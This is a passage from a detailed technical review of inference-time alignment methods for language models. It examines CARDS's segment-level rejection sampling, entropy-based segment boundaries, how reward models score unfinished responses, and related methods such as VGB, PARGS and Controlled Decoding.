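A higher r* nearly always increases the number of calls, but its effect on the reward is less regular. At β = 0.7, raising r* from 8.5 to 9.0 adds 181 calls, yet the average reward falls from 8.71 to 8.48. Li and colleagues recommend values of β between 0.5 and 0.8, where the reward and the number of calls are both good. In their results, the reward peaks at β = 0.4 for two of the three targets and is well below its highest value at β = 1.0 for all three, although they describe the peak as lying between 0.7 and 1.0.

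The top row is puzzling because its results should be close to those for the hard threshold. At β = 0.1 the test is almost a hard threshold, since a candidate only 0.3 points below τ has a 5% chance of passing. Yet with r* = 8.5, the reward is 1.16 points lower and the number of calls is 65% higher. A limit on redraws could lower the reward, because the software would sometimes have to keep a weak candidate after many failed attempts, but it would explain the gap between the two runs only if they handled the limit differently.

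### Why do calls rise again at high β?

As β rises from 0.1 to about 0.7, the test becomes more lenient and CARDS needs fewer calls, as expected. Beyond β = 1.0, the number of calls rises again. This is probably because CARDS never removes a segment once it has accepted it, though this is an interpretation of the figures. A lenient test would accept weak segments early, and these would lower the score of every later candidate while the threshold keeps rising.

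In the earlier example, a candidate that brings the prefix to a score of 5.0 at token 64, where the threshold is 7.5, has a 3% chance of passing at β = 0.7 and a 29% chance at β = 2. If it passes at β = 2 and later segments leave the score at 5.0, the chance of passing falls to 17% by token 128, where the threshold is 8.5. The software then needs about six attempts for a segment, compared with one for a response that had reached 8.5.

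The measurements fit this account reasonably well. At β = 2 and r* = 8.5, the average final reward is 3.50. A prefix with that score has an 8% chance of passing at the end of a full-length response, so it needs about 12 attempts on average. Over the whole response, the base model generated at least 8.5 tokens for each token in the final text, which is a plausible average if the early segments pass more easily.

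Segments also get shorter at high β. Dividing base-model calls by reward calls gives 27 tokens per candidate at β = 0.1, 22 at β = 0.7 and 10 at β = 2, possibly because the base model is more uncertain when it continues poor text, so its segments end sooner. This would explain why reward calls rise even faster than base-model calls, from 34 at β = 0.7 to 112 at β = 2.

Weak prefixes don't fully explain why CARDS averages a reward of only 3.50 at β = 2, when Li and colleagues report 5.80 for the unsteered LLaMA model. As β grows, every candidate's chance of passing approaches 100%, so CARDS should eventually behave like the unsteered model. A test that favours higher scores should not pull the average below the unsteered model's. The penalty on longer candidates may contribute to the gap, as may a difference in how the unsteered model's tokens were sampled.

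### Does CARDS sample from the target distribution?

CARDS only approximates the target distribution, even if the reward model scores every prefix perfectly. Like quasi-rejection sampling of complete responses, it treats all candidates above the threshold the same. At token 64 in the example, it always accepts both a candidate that scores 7.5 and one that scores 9.0, although the target distribution at β = 0.7 would multiply the second candidate's base-model probability by a factor 8.5 times as large.

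This matters most when the threshold is low compared with the rewards the base model can reach. On Mistral 7B, Li and colleagues aimed for r* = 9.0 and got an average reward of 12.49. Many accepted responses must have been far above the threshold, so the error bound that Eikema and colleagues proved for quasi-rejection sampling is little reassurance here.

An exact test would need a threshold that no candidate can exceed. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes such a test for models that build their output in steps. If the estimated value of each partial output is divided by β, and B is an upper bound on all the results, then accepting each step with probability exp(value/β − B) samples exactly from the distribution that the estimates define. B equals the bound on the reward divided by β, so stronger steering (a smaller β) makes B larger, and the computation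 needed rises exponentially. With rewards between −5 and 5 and β = 0.7, a candidate with the lowest value would pass about once in 1.6 million attempts. The paper concludes that strong alignment is computationally infeasible this way.

CARDS avoids this by guessing r*. Li and colleagues set it slightly above the average reward that ARGS, the token-level method, achieved with the same reward model. They use this value for every prompt, but Bradley–Terry training constrains only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. A reward of 8.5 may therefore be easy to reach for one prompt and almost impossible for another. The threshold starts at a value that depends on the prompt's own score, but it always ends at r*. As a result, CARDS may barely filter the responses to some prompts and use most of its computation on others.

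The probabilistic test doesn't guarantee a reward above the chosen threshold, although Li and colleagues write that their method is "guaranteed to generate responses with higher rewards than that score". Every candidate below the threshold has some chance of passing. At β = 0.7, a response that ends 1.6 points short still passes 10% of the time. In their main LLaMA experiment, the average reward fell short of its target, at 8.30 against 8.5. Across the 45 combinations of β and r* that they tried, the average reached the target in only eight, and never when the target was 9.0.

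A hard threshold with no limit on redraws guarantees that a response ends with a reward of at least τ(t) for its length. A short response can still fall below the full target r*, because it ends before τ(t) reaches r*. In the example, a response that ends at token 64 only has to reach 7.5, one point below r*.

### What happens when an accepted segment turns out badly?

CARDS never revisits a segment it has accepted, so it can get stuck after one that looked good. In the idealised seven-segment case, if half of the good-looking opening segments have no good continuation, whole-response sampling needs 256 drafts on average instead of 128, but it always finishes because each draft starts afresh. Segment-level sampling with a hard threshold accepts one of these openings half the time and then redraws the second segment forever.

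A limit on attempts prevents endless redrawing. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* describes a fixed number of attempts per segment as typical, after which the software keeps the best candidate so far. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses two limits in a similar method for reasoning steps. The first caps the attempts at each step, and if they all fail, the software keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The second caps the number of rejections in the whole response, after which the software accepts every further step without testing it.

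Limits like these bound the running time, but they also let in text that failed the test. If each candidate has a 12% chance of passing, all 20 attempts fail about 8% of the time. This is most likely when the prefix is already weak, and then even the best of the 20 candidates may be poor.

Small errors can also add up even when no single segment is a trap. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a target distribution that forbids c, so every sequence of a's and b's should be equally likely. If the scores overrate each prefix ending in a by 20%, the software picks a 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the output and the target is less than 5% after one letter, about 35% after 100 letters and about 85% after 1,000. The scoring error never gets larger, but each choice adds to the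 bias and the software never revisits earlier choices.

A delay in the scores can be just as harmful. In another of their examples, the score of a prefix reflects every step except the latest one. The scores then can't guide the choice of the next step, so the output is the same as without steering. A bad choice would still lower the score, but only one step later. An assistant's answer can have the same problem if a sentence seems harmless until the next one shows where it was leading. CARDS would respond to the lower score by redrawing the second sentence, although the first caused the problem.

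Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB that can remove the latest segment as well as add a new one. It starts from an estimated value for each prefix, which plays the role of the average of exp(r/β) over its completions. When the software moves, it goes back with probability

$$P(\text{back}) = \frac{\hat V(\text{current prefix})}{\hat V(\text{current prefix}) + \text{average } \hat V \text{ of its continuations}}$$

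where the average weights each continuation by its probability under the base model. If the current prefix has an estimated value of 4 and its continuations average 4 as well, going back and going forward are equally likely. If the continuations average only 1, the chance of going back is 80%. A segment that looked good but leads nowhere therefore tends to disappear.

If the scores for complete responses are exact and the estimates for prefixes are within a constant factor of the truth, the distribution of VGB's finished responses can be made as close to the target as desired. But VGB takes far more steps than plain segment-level sampling. Its number of steps grows with the cube of the number of segments, or with the square after a modification, while plain sampling's grows linearly.

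VGB's experiments also differ from CARDS's task. In one test, a small model had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket was closed correctly. VGB reached a combination of accuracy and variety that neither segment-level rejection sampling nor a segment-level version of Best-of-N beat on both measures, with about as many base-model queries as they used. In another test, a half-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of the test cases were closer to the target distribution with VGB than with plain step-by-step sampling, with an error of 70 compared with 92. Both tests used a reward that is either 0 or 1, so they don't show whether backtracking would be worth the extra computation with a general reward model.

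Going back also doesn't help if the base model rarely writes a good continuation from any prefix. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* addresses this case by inserting tokens into the response. At points of high uncertainty, the method uses the reward model's gradients to choose a token that should raise the reward, and the base model continues from there. The method repeats this several times for each segment and keeps the highest-scoring version, but it doesn't reopen earlier segments either.

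## How does the model's uncertainty decide where a segment ends?

CARDS ends a segment where the base model's probabilities for the next token are widely spread, as measured by their entropy. Calculating the entropy doesn't require running either model again. Li and colleagues chose this rule because they expect a language model to be confident in the middle of a phrase and uncertain at the start of the next one.

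### Next-token entropy

At position t, the entropy is

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. They contribute 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150 to the entropy, which totals about 0.39 nats. If 20 tokens are equally likely, each contributes 0.150 and the entropy is log 20, or about 3.0 nats. For an entropy H, exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. It is about 1.5 in the confident case and 20 in the uncertain one.

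Entropy can be high even when one token is much more likely than any other. If one token has a probability of 60% and 336 others share the remaining 40% equally, the entropy is also 3.0 nats.

### The boundary rule

A segment ends just before token t if the entropy H(t) reaches a threshold $\tau_u$. Li and colleagues set this threshold to 3.0 for their LLaMA model and 2.0 for Mistral 7B, which are the entropies of a choice among about 20 and 7 equally likely tokens. If the entropy stays below the threshold, the segment ends at a length cap, for example 32 tokens.

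The check needs no extra model call because the base model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Adding up 32,000 terms takes almost no time compared with the roughly 14 billion operations in one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. If the reward test then accepts the segment, the software can draw the next token from the probabilities it already has.

The pseudocode in Li and colleagues' paper checks the entropy before every token, including the first token of a new segment. But the entropy there is usually above the threshold, since that is why the previous segment ended. A working program has to skip the check on a segment's first token, or it would produce empty segments.

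Ending a segment at an uncertain point also makes the candidates for the next segment more varied, whether or not the segment is a complete unit of meaning. If the possible first tokens have probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, two candidates begin with the same token about 82% of the time, and a new attempt after a rejection may largely repeat the first. With 20 equally likely tokens, two candidates begin with the same token only 5% of the time.

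### Segmenting a short answer

The example below applies a threshold of 3.0 to this answer: "A lease usually has lower monthly payments, but you have to return the car. If you drive a lot, buying may be cheaper." The entropies are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Segment | Tokens | Entropy at first token | Highest entropy at later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lease usually has lower monthly payments, | 8 | 3.4 | 2.3 ("usually") |
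| but you have to return the car. | 8 | 3.1 | 1.4 ("have") |
| If you | 2 | 3.6 | 0.3 ("you") |
| drive a lot, buying may be cheaper. | 9 | 3.2 | 1.5 ("may") |

After the first comma, the sentence could continue in many ways. The entropy rises to 3.1, so the software ends the segment there and gets a reward score.

The first two segments are meaningful clauses, but "If you" is only the start of one. Many verbs could follow it, so the entropy rises in the middle of the clause. The reward model then has to score a response that ends in two words with almost no content.

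A threshold of 2.0 would also start a segment at "usually", making five in total. A threshold of 3.3 would start a new segment only at "If", and the two segments would match the two sentences.

### Does high entropy mark a new unit of meaning?

Li and colleagues write that earlier research observed this pattern in pretrained models, but the study they cite, *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), doesn't support the claim because it didn't measure next-token entropy within or between segments. It used multiple-choice questions to compare the answer letter that a model rates most probable as its first token with the answer in the text it then writes. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed in more than 60% of cases on opinion questions, partly because the model often began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. The only entropy the study reports measures how much a model's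 answers vary when the options are reordered.

*Swordsman* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text out of order. Within a phrase, grammar and meaning restrict each token in a similar way, so entropy should change little from one position to the next. It should jump at a phrase boundary, where the range of possible tokens widens. The argument assumes that phrases are coherent and differ clearly from their neighbours. It supports looking for a sudden rise in entropy, whereas CARDS uses a fixed threshold.

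*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) divides texts into nested chunks of meaning and finds that this structure accounts for much of the texts' average entropy. But an average over a whole text doesn't show whether entropy peaks at chunk boundaries.

More direct tests come from training, where several teams have used entropy to divide responses before assigning rewards. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, used the same rule as CARDS with a threshold of 1.75. They trained a reward model to score individual segments and then used it to train Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They repeated this with other ways of dividing the text, training a matching reward model each time. The results below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares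 responses with those of a reference model, adjusted for response length:

| Unit that receives a reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Entropy-based segment | 31.1% |
| Single token | 27.8% |
| Whole response | 27.1% |
| Text between punctuation marks | 25.6% |
| No further training | 18.9% |

The entropy-based segments did best on this benchmark and two others, though their lead over punctuation was smaller on Arena-Hard, one of those two (34.0% against 32.8%). The punctuation rule split text at commas, colons and line breaks as well as full stops, so its segments were often shorter than a sentence.

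This supports entropy as a way to divide text for training, but CARDS relies on an ordinary reward model, trained on whole responses. When Yin and colleagues used that kind of model to score the entropy-based segments, the win rate fell to 14.4%, lower than before training. They also cite the CARDS paper as evidence for the pattern, so their reasoning does not independently confirm it.

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in mathematics. It splits each solution at its five highest entropy peaks, at least ten tokens apart, and scores the pieces with a process reward model, which judges individual steps of reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with these scores solved 64.4% of the test problems, compared with 29.8% when the pieces were of equal length and 2.4% when the splits were random.

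But the same model solved 49.8% before this training, with four worked examples in the prompt, and 61.2% after training with rewards for the final answer alone. Equal and random splits therefore made the model much worse than it was before. This suggests that training broke down, so the gap probably overstates the advantage of entropy-based splits. Their advantage over training without any splits is 3.2 percentage points.

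In *More Bang for the Buck*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used high-entropy tokens to mark steps, but to train a process reward model. With 1.5% of the training data, that model performed comparably to a leading model from the Qwen family. The experiment compared two complete training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the step boundaries.

### When entropy gives poor boundaries

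Ding and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, in mathematical reasoning, entropy often peaks at words such as "wait" and "however". But it can also peak at a number, a name or a letter. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models to adjust how long they reason, therefore counts a token only if its entropy is in the top 5% of the current batch and it is on a list of words that signal a new step, such as "but" and "therefore". The list leaves out digits and tokens such as "A" and "B". CARDS has no such filter, so it may end a segment just before a date or a price.

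Uncertain tokens also tend to cluster. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, found this in reasoning, programming and agent tasks, using models with 14 to 480 billion parameters. They consider the entropy of a single token too noisy to be reliable. Under the CARDS rule, four uncertain tokens in a row would produce three one-token segments, each needing its own reward call.

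Zhao and colleagues treat the cluster as a unit instead. Each cluster starts at a token with very high entropy and ends only after two consecutive tokens with low entropy. They use these units to choose between finished responses, so the approach is untested for placing reward calls. A simpler way to avoid very short segments is the minimum distance of ten tokens that Ding and colleagues use. Clusters can't have been a dominant problem in CARDS's LLaMA experiments, where most segments had up to 20 tokens and the average was about 18.

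A well-placed boundary doesn't show whether the text before it is good. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that high entropy can come from useful exploration or from confusion, and low entropy from justified confidence or from committing too early to a wrong answer. A model can write a fluent false statement without any rise in entropy, and then only the reward model can catch the error.

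### Choosing the threshold

Li and colleagues found their thresholds by trying a range of values, and they warn that reproducing their results depends on choosing a suitable threshold. They recommend adjusting it for each model until a response has 5 to 10 segments. For a 128-token response, that averages 13 to 26 tokens per segment.

A higher threshold makes segments longer. If it is too high, nearly every segment reaches the length cap, and the method just splits the text into four segments of 32 tokens. If it is too low, the reward model has to score many short segments. Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. Thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25 gave average segments of 10 to 22 tokens and good results, while a threshold of 1.5 gave shorter segments and a weaker model.

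A threshold chosen on human writing won't suit generated text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives about 2.5 nats per token as typical of natural language. A threshold of 3.0 is only slightly above this, so it would probably cut human text into very small pieces. But in the LLaMA model's own output, only about one token in 18 starts a new segment.

Context strongly affects entropy. In the same study, the average fell from 2.5 to 0.06 nats when the model had already seen the same passage divided into different tokens. A response that copies a passage from the prompt would therefore have almost no entropy boundaries, even between sentences, so the length cap would have to end its segments.

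Training can also lower the entropy. According to Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning concentrate probability on the sequences they reward. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models settle on a topic before they write their first token. For example, a model prompted to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" has in effect already chosen the food. When the experimenters disrupted that choice, the entropy of later tokens rose. Differences in training may be one reason Mistral needs a lower threshold than LLaMA, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

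The software that runs the model can limit how high the measured entropy goes. *InfoDensity* (2026), a method for training models to reason more concisely, calculates entropy from only the 20 most probable tokens, so the result can never exceed log 20, or 2.996 nats. With this calculation, the LLaMA threshold of 3.0 would never end a segment. An operator would need the full set of probabilities or a lower threshold.

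A relative threshold would be easier to transfer between models. The top 5% in *ARES* is about six tokens in a 128-token response, which would give roughly seven segments if each were a boundary. But CARDS has to place each boundary before the rest of the response is generated, so it can't rank all the response's tokens first. It could instead take the cut-off from a sample of the same model's earlier responses. Batches complicate this further, because Li and colleagues end the segments of all responses in a batch together, based on their average entropy.

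### Other ways to end a segment

Li and colleagues considered two other measures of uncertainty. Maximum class probability is the probability of the most likely token, and a low value means the model is uncertain. Evidential uncertainty is calculated by treating the model's raw outputs as amounts of evidence for each token, and it is high when the total evidence is small.

Maximum class probability and entropy can order two cases differently by uncertainty. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. In the earlier case, where one token has 60% and 336 others share the rest, it is 3.0 nats. The second case is therefore far more uncertain by entropy but slightly less uncertain by maximum class probability.

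Li and colleagues applied all three measures to one example sentence and chose entropy because it gave only a few points of high uncertainty. This is weak evidence, because the number of such points depends on the threshold set for each measure, and they report no rewards or model calls for the other two.

Fixed-length segments need neither a threshold nor access to probabilities, and they keep the responses in a batch aligned. *InfoDensity* uses 50-token chunks during training because a model that is still exploring may format its steps irregularly, which makes blank lines unreliable as boundaries. But fixed-length cuts ignore the content. With ten tokens per segment, the leasing answer would break after "but you" and after "drive a". Li and colleagues argue that reward models score such fragments less accurately.

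Full stops are another simple option, and Li and colleagues compared them with the entropy rule on Mistral 7B:

| Segment ends at | Average reward | GPT-4 score | Claude 3 score | Base-model calls | Reward calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29 |
| Full stop | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 | 39 |

Ending segments at full stops did better than the entropy rule on all three quality measures but took 55% more base-model calls and 34% more reward calls. The 1.27-point difference in reward is well above the 0.32-point difference between this run of the entropy rule and the one in Li and colleagues' main experiment, but the difference in Claude 3 scores is no larger than it is between those two runs.

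Splitting at full stops takes more compute than the entropy rule, mainly because it generates a third more candidates. Li and colleagues suggest that the entropy rule takes less because its segments are shorter, but this explains the smaller part of the difference. Dividing base-model calls by reward calls gives about 19 tokens per candidate for the entropy rule and 22 for full stops, a difference of only 16%.

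Rejecting more candidates also makes selection stricter, which may explain some of the higher reward. A fairer test would raise the target reward for the entropy rule until both methods used the same number of calls and then compare the quality of their responses.

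## Can a reward model score an unfinished response?

An ordinary reward model can give some guidance on an unfinished response, but it is trained on finished ones, so nothing in its training ensures that the guidance is right. This matters for ARGS, CARDS and other methods that intervene during generation, because they need scores for unfinished responses.

### What the training leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses and still give prefixes arbitrary scores. They write the score of a text as the sum of its token rewards. The loss depends only on the sum for the whole response, so there are more unknown token rewards than equations to determine them.

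Suppose a three-token response has a total reward of 6. Token rewards of 2, 2 and 2 give scores of 2, 4 and 6 after the first, second and third tokens. Token rewards of 0, 0 and 6 give scores of 0, 0 and 6, while 9, −5 and 2 give 9, 4 and 6. All three sets of token rewards have the same loss, because they give the finished response the same score.

If every response followed the 0, 0, 6 pattern, token-level guidance would have no effect until the last token, because all the candidates would get the same score at each earlier step. CARDS would accept good and bad segments equally often.

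The theorem is about the loss and doesn't describe how trained networks behave. A network applies the same weights to every text, and its training data include short answers that resemble the openings of longer ones, so its prefix scores are unlikely to be completely arbitrary. In Rashid and colleagues' own experiment on summarising Reddit posts, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, even though its reward model was trained on whole summaries. Some of that gain may come from ARGS picking tokens greedily while the unsteered model sampled them, but useless scores would be unlikely to improve the reward this much.

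Rashid and colleagues also compared prefix scores with human judgement. They took 40 pairs of summaries, cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left ten uncut. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model's scores matched their choices on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the uncut pairs. Agreement on the shortened pairs was no better than chance, but the sample is very small. Random guessing would match at least eight of ten judgements about 5% of the time. People may also be poor judges of a fragment, so low agreement doesn't show that the reward model was wrong.

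### What should a prefix score measure?

Exact sampling weights each candidate by the average of exp(r/β) over its possible completions. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β puts this average on the same scale as the reward:

$$S(x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{\geq t} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This is the exact prefix score. For a finished response there is nothing left to average over, and S equals the reward.

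A simpler quantity is the mean reward of the possible completions:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{\geq t} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call this the value function. It is never higher than S, and the gap can be large. Suppose a steady prefix always leads to a reward of 5, and a risky prefix leads to 0 or 10 equally often. Both have a mean future reward of 5. At β = 0.7, the exact score is 5 for the steady prefix and about 9.5 for the risky one:

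$$0.7 \times \log\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{0/0.7} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{10/0.7}\right) \approx 9.5$$

If the base model writes both prefixes equally often, the risky one is about 630 times as likely under the target distribution. The gap narrows with weaker steering, as the risky prefix's exact score falls from 8.6 at β = 2 to 6.2 at β = 10.

The high score makes sense if the software keeps steering after it accepts the prefix, because it can then discard the endings that earn 0 and keep those that earn 10. If the base model finished the response without steering, both prefixes would earn 5 on average, and the mean would be the right measure. The exact score depends most on the highest predicted rewards, including any that come from errors in the reward model.

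In less extreme cases, if the rewards of the completions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the exact score is V + σ²/(2β). At β = 0.7, the second term is 0.7 points for σ = 1 and 2.9 points for σ = 2. If every candidate has the same standard deviation, this term doesn't affect which one the target distribution favours. If two candidates have equal means but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the target distribution gives the more variable one about 21 times as much weight, while scoring by the mean would treat them as equal.

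### The two approximations in CARDS

Li and colleagues get from the exact score to the one CARDS uses in two steps. They first replace S with V, citing a property of value functions in "soft" reinforcement learning, which penalizes moving away from the base model. But the value function in soft reinforcement learning is normally S, while Li and colleagues define V as the plain mean. The property therefore doesn't justify the replacement, which is accurate only if each candidate's completions have similar rewards.

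They then replace V with the reward model's score for the prefix alone, r(x, y<t). They argue that this is natural because reward models are usually fine-tuned from base models, and that their measurements support it. They claim this only for prefixes that end at an uncertainty-based boundary, whereas token-level methods need accurate scores after every token. Being fine-tuned from a base model may help a reward model predict how a text will continue, but the training loss doesn't require it to.

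The second replacement, which treats a prefix's reward as its expected final reward, can't be exact, because longer prefixes tend to score higher. If the two were equal, the average reward over the base model's prefixes would be the same at every length, because averaging the expected final reward over all prefixes of a given length gives the average final reward.

The rising threshold in CARDS is meant to offset the effect of length. CARDS also needs the reward model to rank candidates correctly and to get the size of the differences between their rewards right. If prefix rewards vary twice as much as the expected final rewards, the acceptance test behaves as though β were 0.35 instead of 0.7.

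Small scoring errors can distort the choice between prefixes. At β = 0.7, scoring a prefix 0.13 points too high raises its weight by 20%. In Rohatgi and colleagues' three-letter example, an error of that size pulled long outputs far from the target.

### Evidence from CARDS

Li and colleagues tested prefix scores on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people marked the better of two assistant responses. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model and measured its accuracy on prefixes of various lengths. Accuracy here normally means the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Ordinary rewards at uncertainty-based boundaries came closest to the accuracy on full responses. They did better than two alternatives:

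- self-reward, in which the language model evaluates its own unfinished text
- weighted implicit reward, which uses the probabilities of a model trained with DPO.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses to varied instructions, with a Llama 2 reward model. They suggest that accuracy depends mainly on where segments end, and less on the scoring method. But the methods that introduced the two alternatives also use fixed-length segments, so they differ from CARDS in both segmentation and scoring. Scoring fixed-length and uncertainty-based segments with the same reward model would separate the two effects.

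The average reward for rejected responses reportedly stays low in the first half of the response if the uncertainty threshold is suitable. This helps only if preferred responses score higher at the same point.

Li and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the reward for a prefix and the reward for the full response. This correlation is 1 if the two rewards lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It was strong for uncertainty-based segments on both datasets. On HH-RLHF, the relationship became more clearly linear as prefixes grew from a quarter to three quarters of the response.

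Part of that trend is inevitable, because a longer prefix contains more of the text that determines the final reward. Length may also inflate the correlation, because a quarter of a long response is longer than a quarter of a short one, and longer prefixes and longer full responses both tend to score higher.

### A test with fixed-length blocks

A newer test in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar et al., October 2025) suggests that prefix scores can be informative without uncertainty-based boundaries. Quamar and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to answer 50 HH-RLHF prompts in blocks of 32 tokens, and compared the reward after each block with the final reward. The Pearson correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

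They also calculated Kendall's τ, which depends only on how the scores rank the responses. It rose from 0.42 after one block to 0.84 after three. If there are no ties, this means the partial score put 71% of pairs of responses in the same order as the final score after one block, and 92% after three.

Quamar and colleagues argue that fixed-length blocks are good enough with a process reward model, but the scorer in this test is a general preference model with 0.3 billion parameters, which they say was trained on human preference ratings. The result is better evidence about ordinary reward models than about process reward models. The test didn't include uncertainty-based segments, so it doesn't show whether those or fixed-length blocks give more accurate scores.

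The correlation of 0.51 after the first block is hard to interpret. Suppose the four blocks in a 128-token response contribute independently and with equal variance to the final reward. Even a perfectly accurate score for the first block would then have a correlation of only 0.50 with the final reward, because the other three blocks haven't been generated yet. After three blocks, the correlation would be 0.87. Quamar and colleagues measured 0.97, perhaps because some responses had already ended by then or because the later blocks added little.

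Even a prefix score that is useless for choosing between candidates could have a correlation of 0.50 with the final reward. Reward models give higher scores to the responses to some prompts than to others. Suppose these differences between prompts account for half the variance in both the prefix scores and the final rewards, and the rest of the variation in one is unrelated to the rest in the other. The correlation across prompts would then be 0.50, but it would be zero among candidates for the same prompt, which are the only candidates segment-level sampling compares.

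This uncertainty matters most at the start of a response, where Quamar and colleagues found extra candidates most useful. They also found that the variance of the reward scores was highest for the first block and had fallen by more than 75% by the fourth. Scores therefore vary most early in a response, when they predict the final reward least well. Speculative Rejection, which drops weak drafts partway through, also depends on a correlation between partial and final rewards.

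A more direct test would take several prefixes for one prompt, have the base model complete each one many times, and compare the prefix rewards with V and S. This is practical in a study but not while answering a user. In the main LLaMA experiment, CARDS scored about 39 candidates per response. Completing each candidate eight times, at an average of 64 tokens per completion, would take about 20,000 extra tokens, nearly eight times as many as Best-of-20 generates in total.

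### Training the reward model on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut the preferred and the rejected response to the same length and assume that the first cut version is still the better one. The usual Bradley–Terry loss then applies:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{c,\leq i}) - r(x, y_{r,\leq i})\big)$$

Here $y_{c,\leq i}$ and $y_{r,\leq i}$ are the first $i$ tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. The assumption is wrong for some pairs. For example, if two responses differ only in their last sentence, their prefixes before that sentence are identical and must get the same score. Over many pairs, however, a prefix gets a high score if responses that begin with it usually win.

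Rashid and colleagues state that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response starting with one prefix beats a response starting with the other. But a single score per prefix can't always give the right probabilities. If preferences follow the rewards, the steady and risky prefixes from earlier beat each other half the time, so their scores must be equal. Yet against a prefix that always leads to a reward of 10, the risky one wins 25% of the time and the steady one 0.7%, so their scores must differ.

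The trained scores are therefore a compromise and don't equal S. They also reflect how the dataset's responses continue, which may differ from how the base model would continue. Rashid and colleagues show that sampling with these scores doesn't reproduce the target distribution.

For the summaries, the extra training took only about two hours on four GPUs. It gave an existing reward model one more pass over a set of prefixes twice the size of the original dataset. A set 1.5 times the size of the original worked almost as well, with an average reward of 2.32 against 2.36, while a set of the original size gave only 1.64.

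They called the resulting method PARGS and compared it with others on three tasks. A separate reward model, trained on whole responses, scored 100 outputs per method:

| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | UltraFeedback (Zephyr 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
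| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

ARGS decodes greedily, so it is fairest to compare it with greedy PARGS. Training on prefixes raised the reward by 0.49 points on summaries and 0.20 on UltraFeedback, but made no difference on dialogue. Even with sampling, PARGS's lead over ARGS on dialogue was not statistically significant.

On the two tasks with 7-billion-parameter base models, Best-of-10 beat every prefix-scoring method by about a point. It avoids the problem of scoring prefixes by scoring only finished responses, but it multiplies the computation for generation by ten. With Llama 2 and a reward model about one-twentieth its size, PARGS increases the computation by only 47%.

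### Learning the value function

Controlled Decoding, the method from Mudgal and colleagues, predicts V with a separate model called a prefix scorer. They describe two ways to train it.

CD-FUDGE adapts an earlier method, FUDGE. The base model writes complete responses and an ordinary reward model scores them. The prefix scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix by minimizing the squared error. A 128-token response with a reward of 6 therefore provides 128 training examples, all with a target of 6. If many responses share a prefix, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average reward. For the risky prefix, the scorer would be trained on targets of 0 and 10 and learn to predict 5. RAD similarly trains its reward model on every prefix, but uses an existing set of rated texts.

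CD-Q uses the fact that the value of a prefix is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the scorer currently gives the extended prefixes values of 4, 6 and 8, the target for the current prefix is 5.4. At the end of a response, the target is the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model or a person wrote, but training requires the base model's probabilities.

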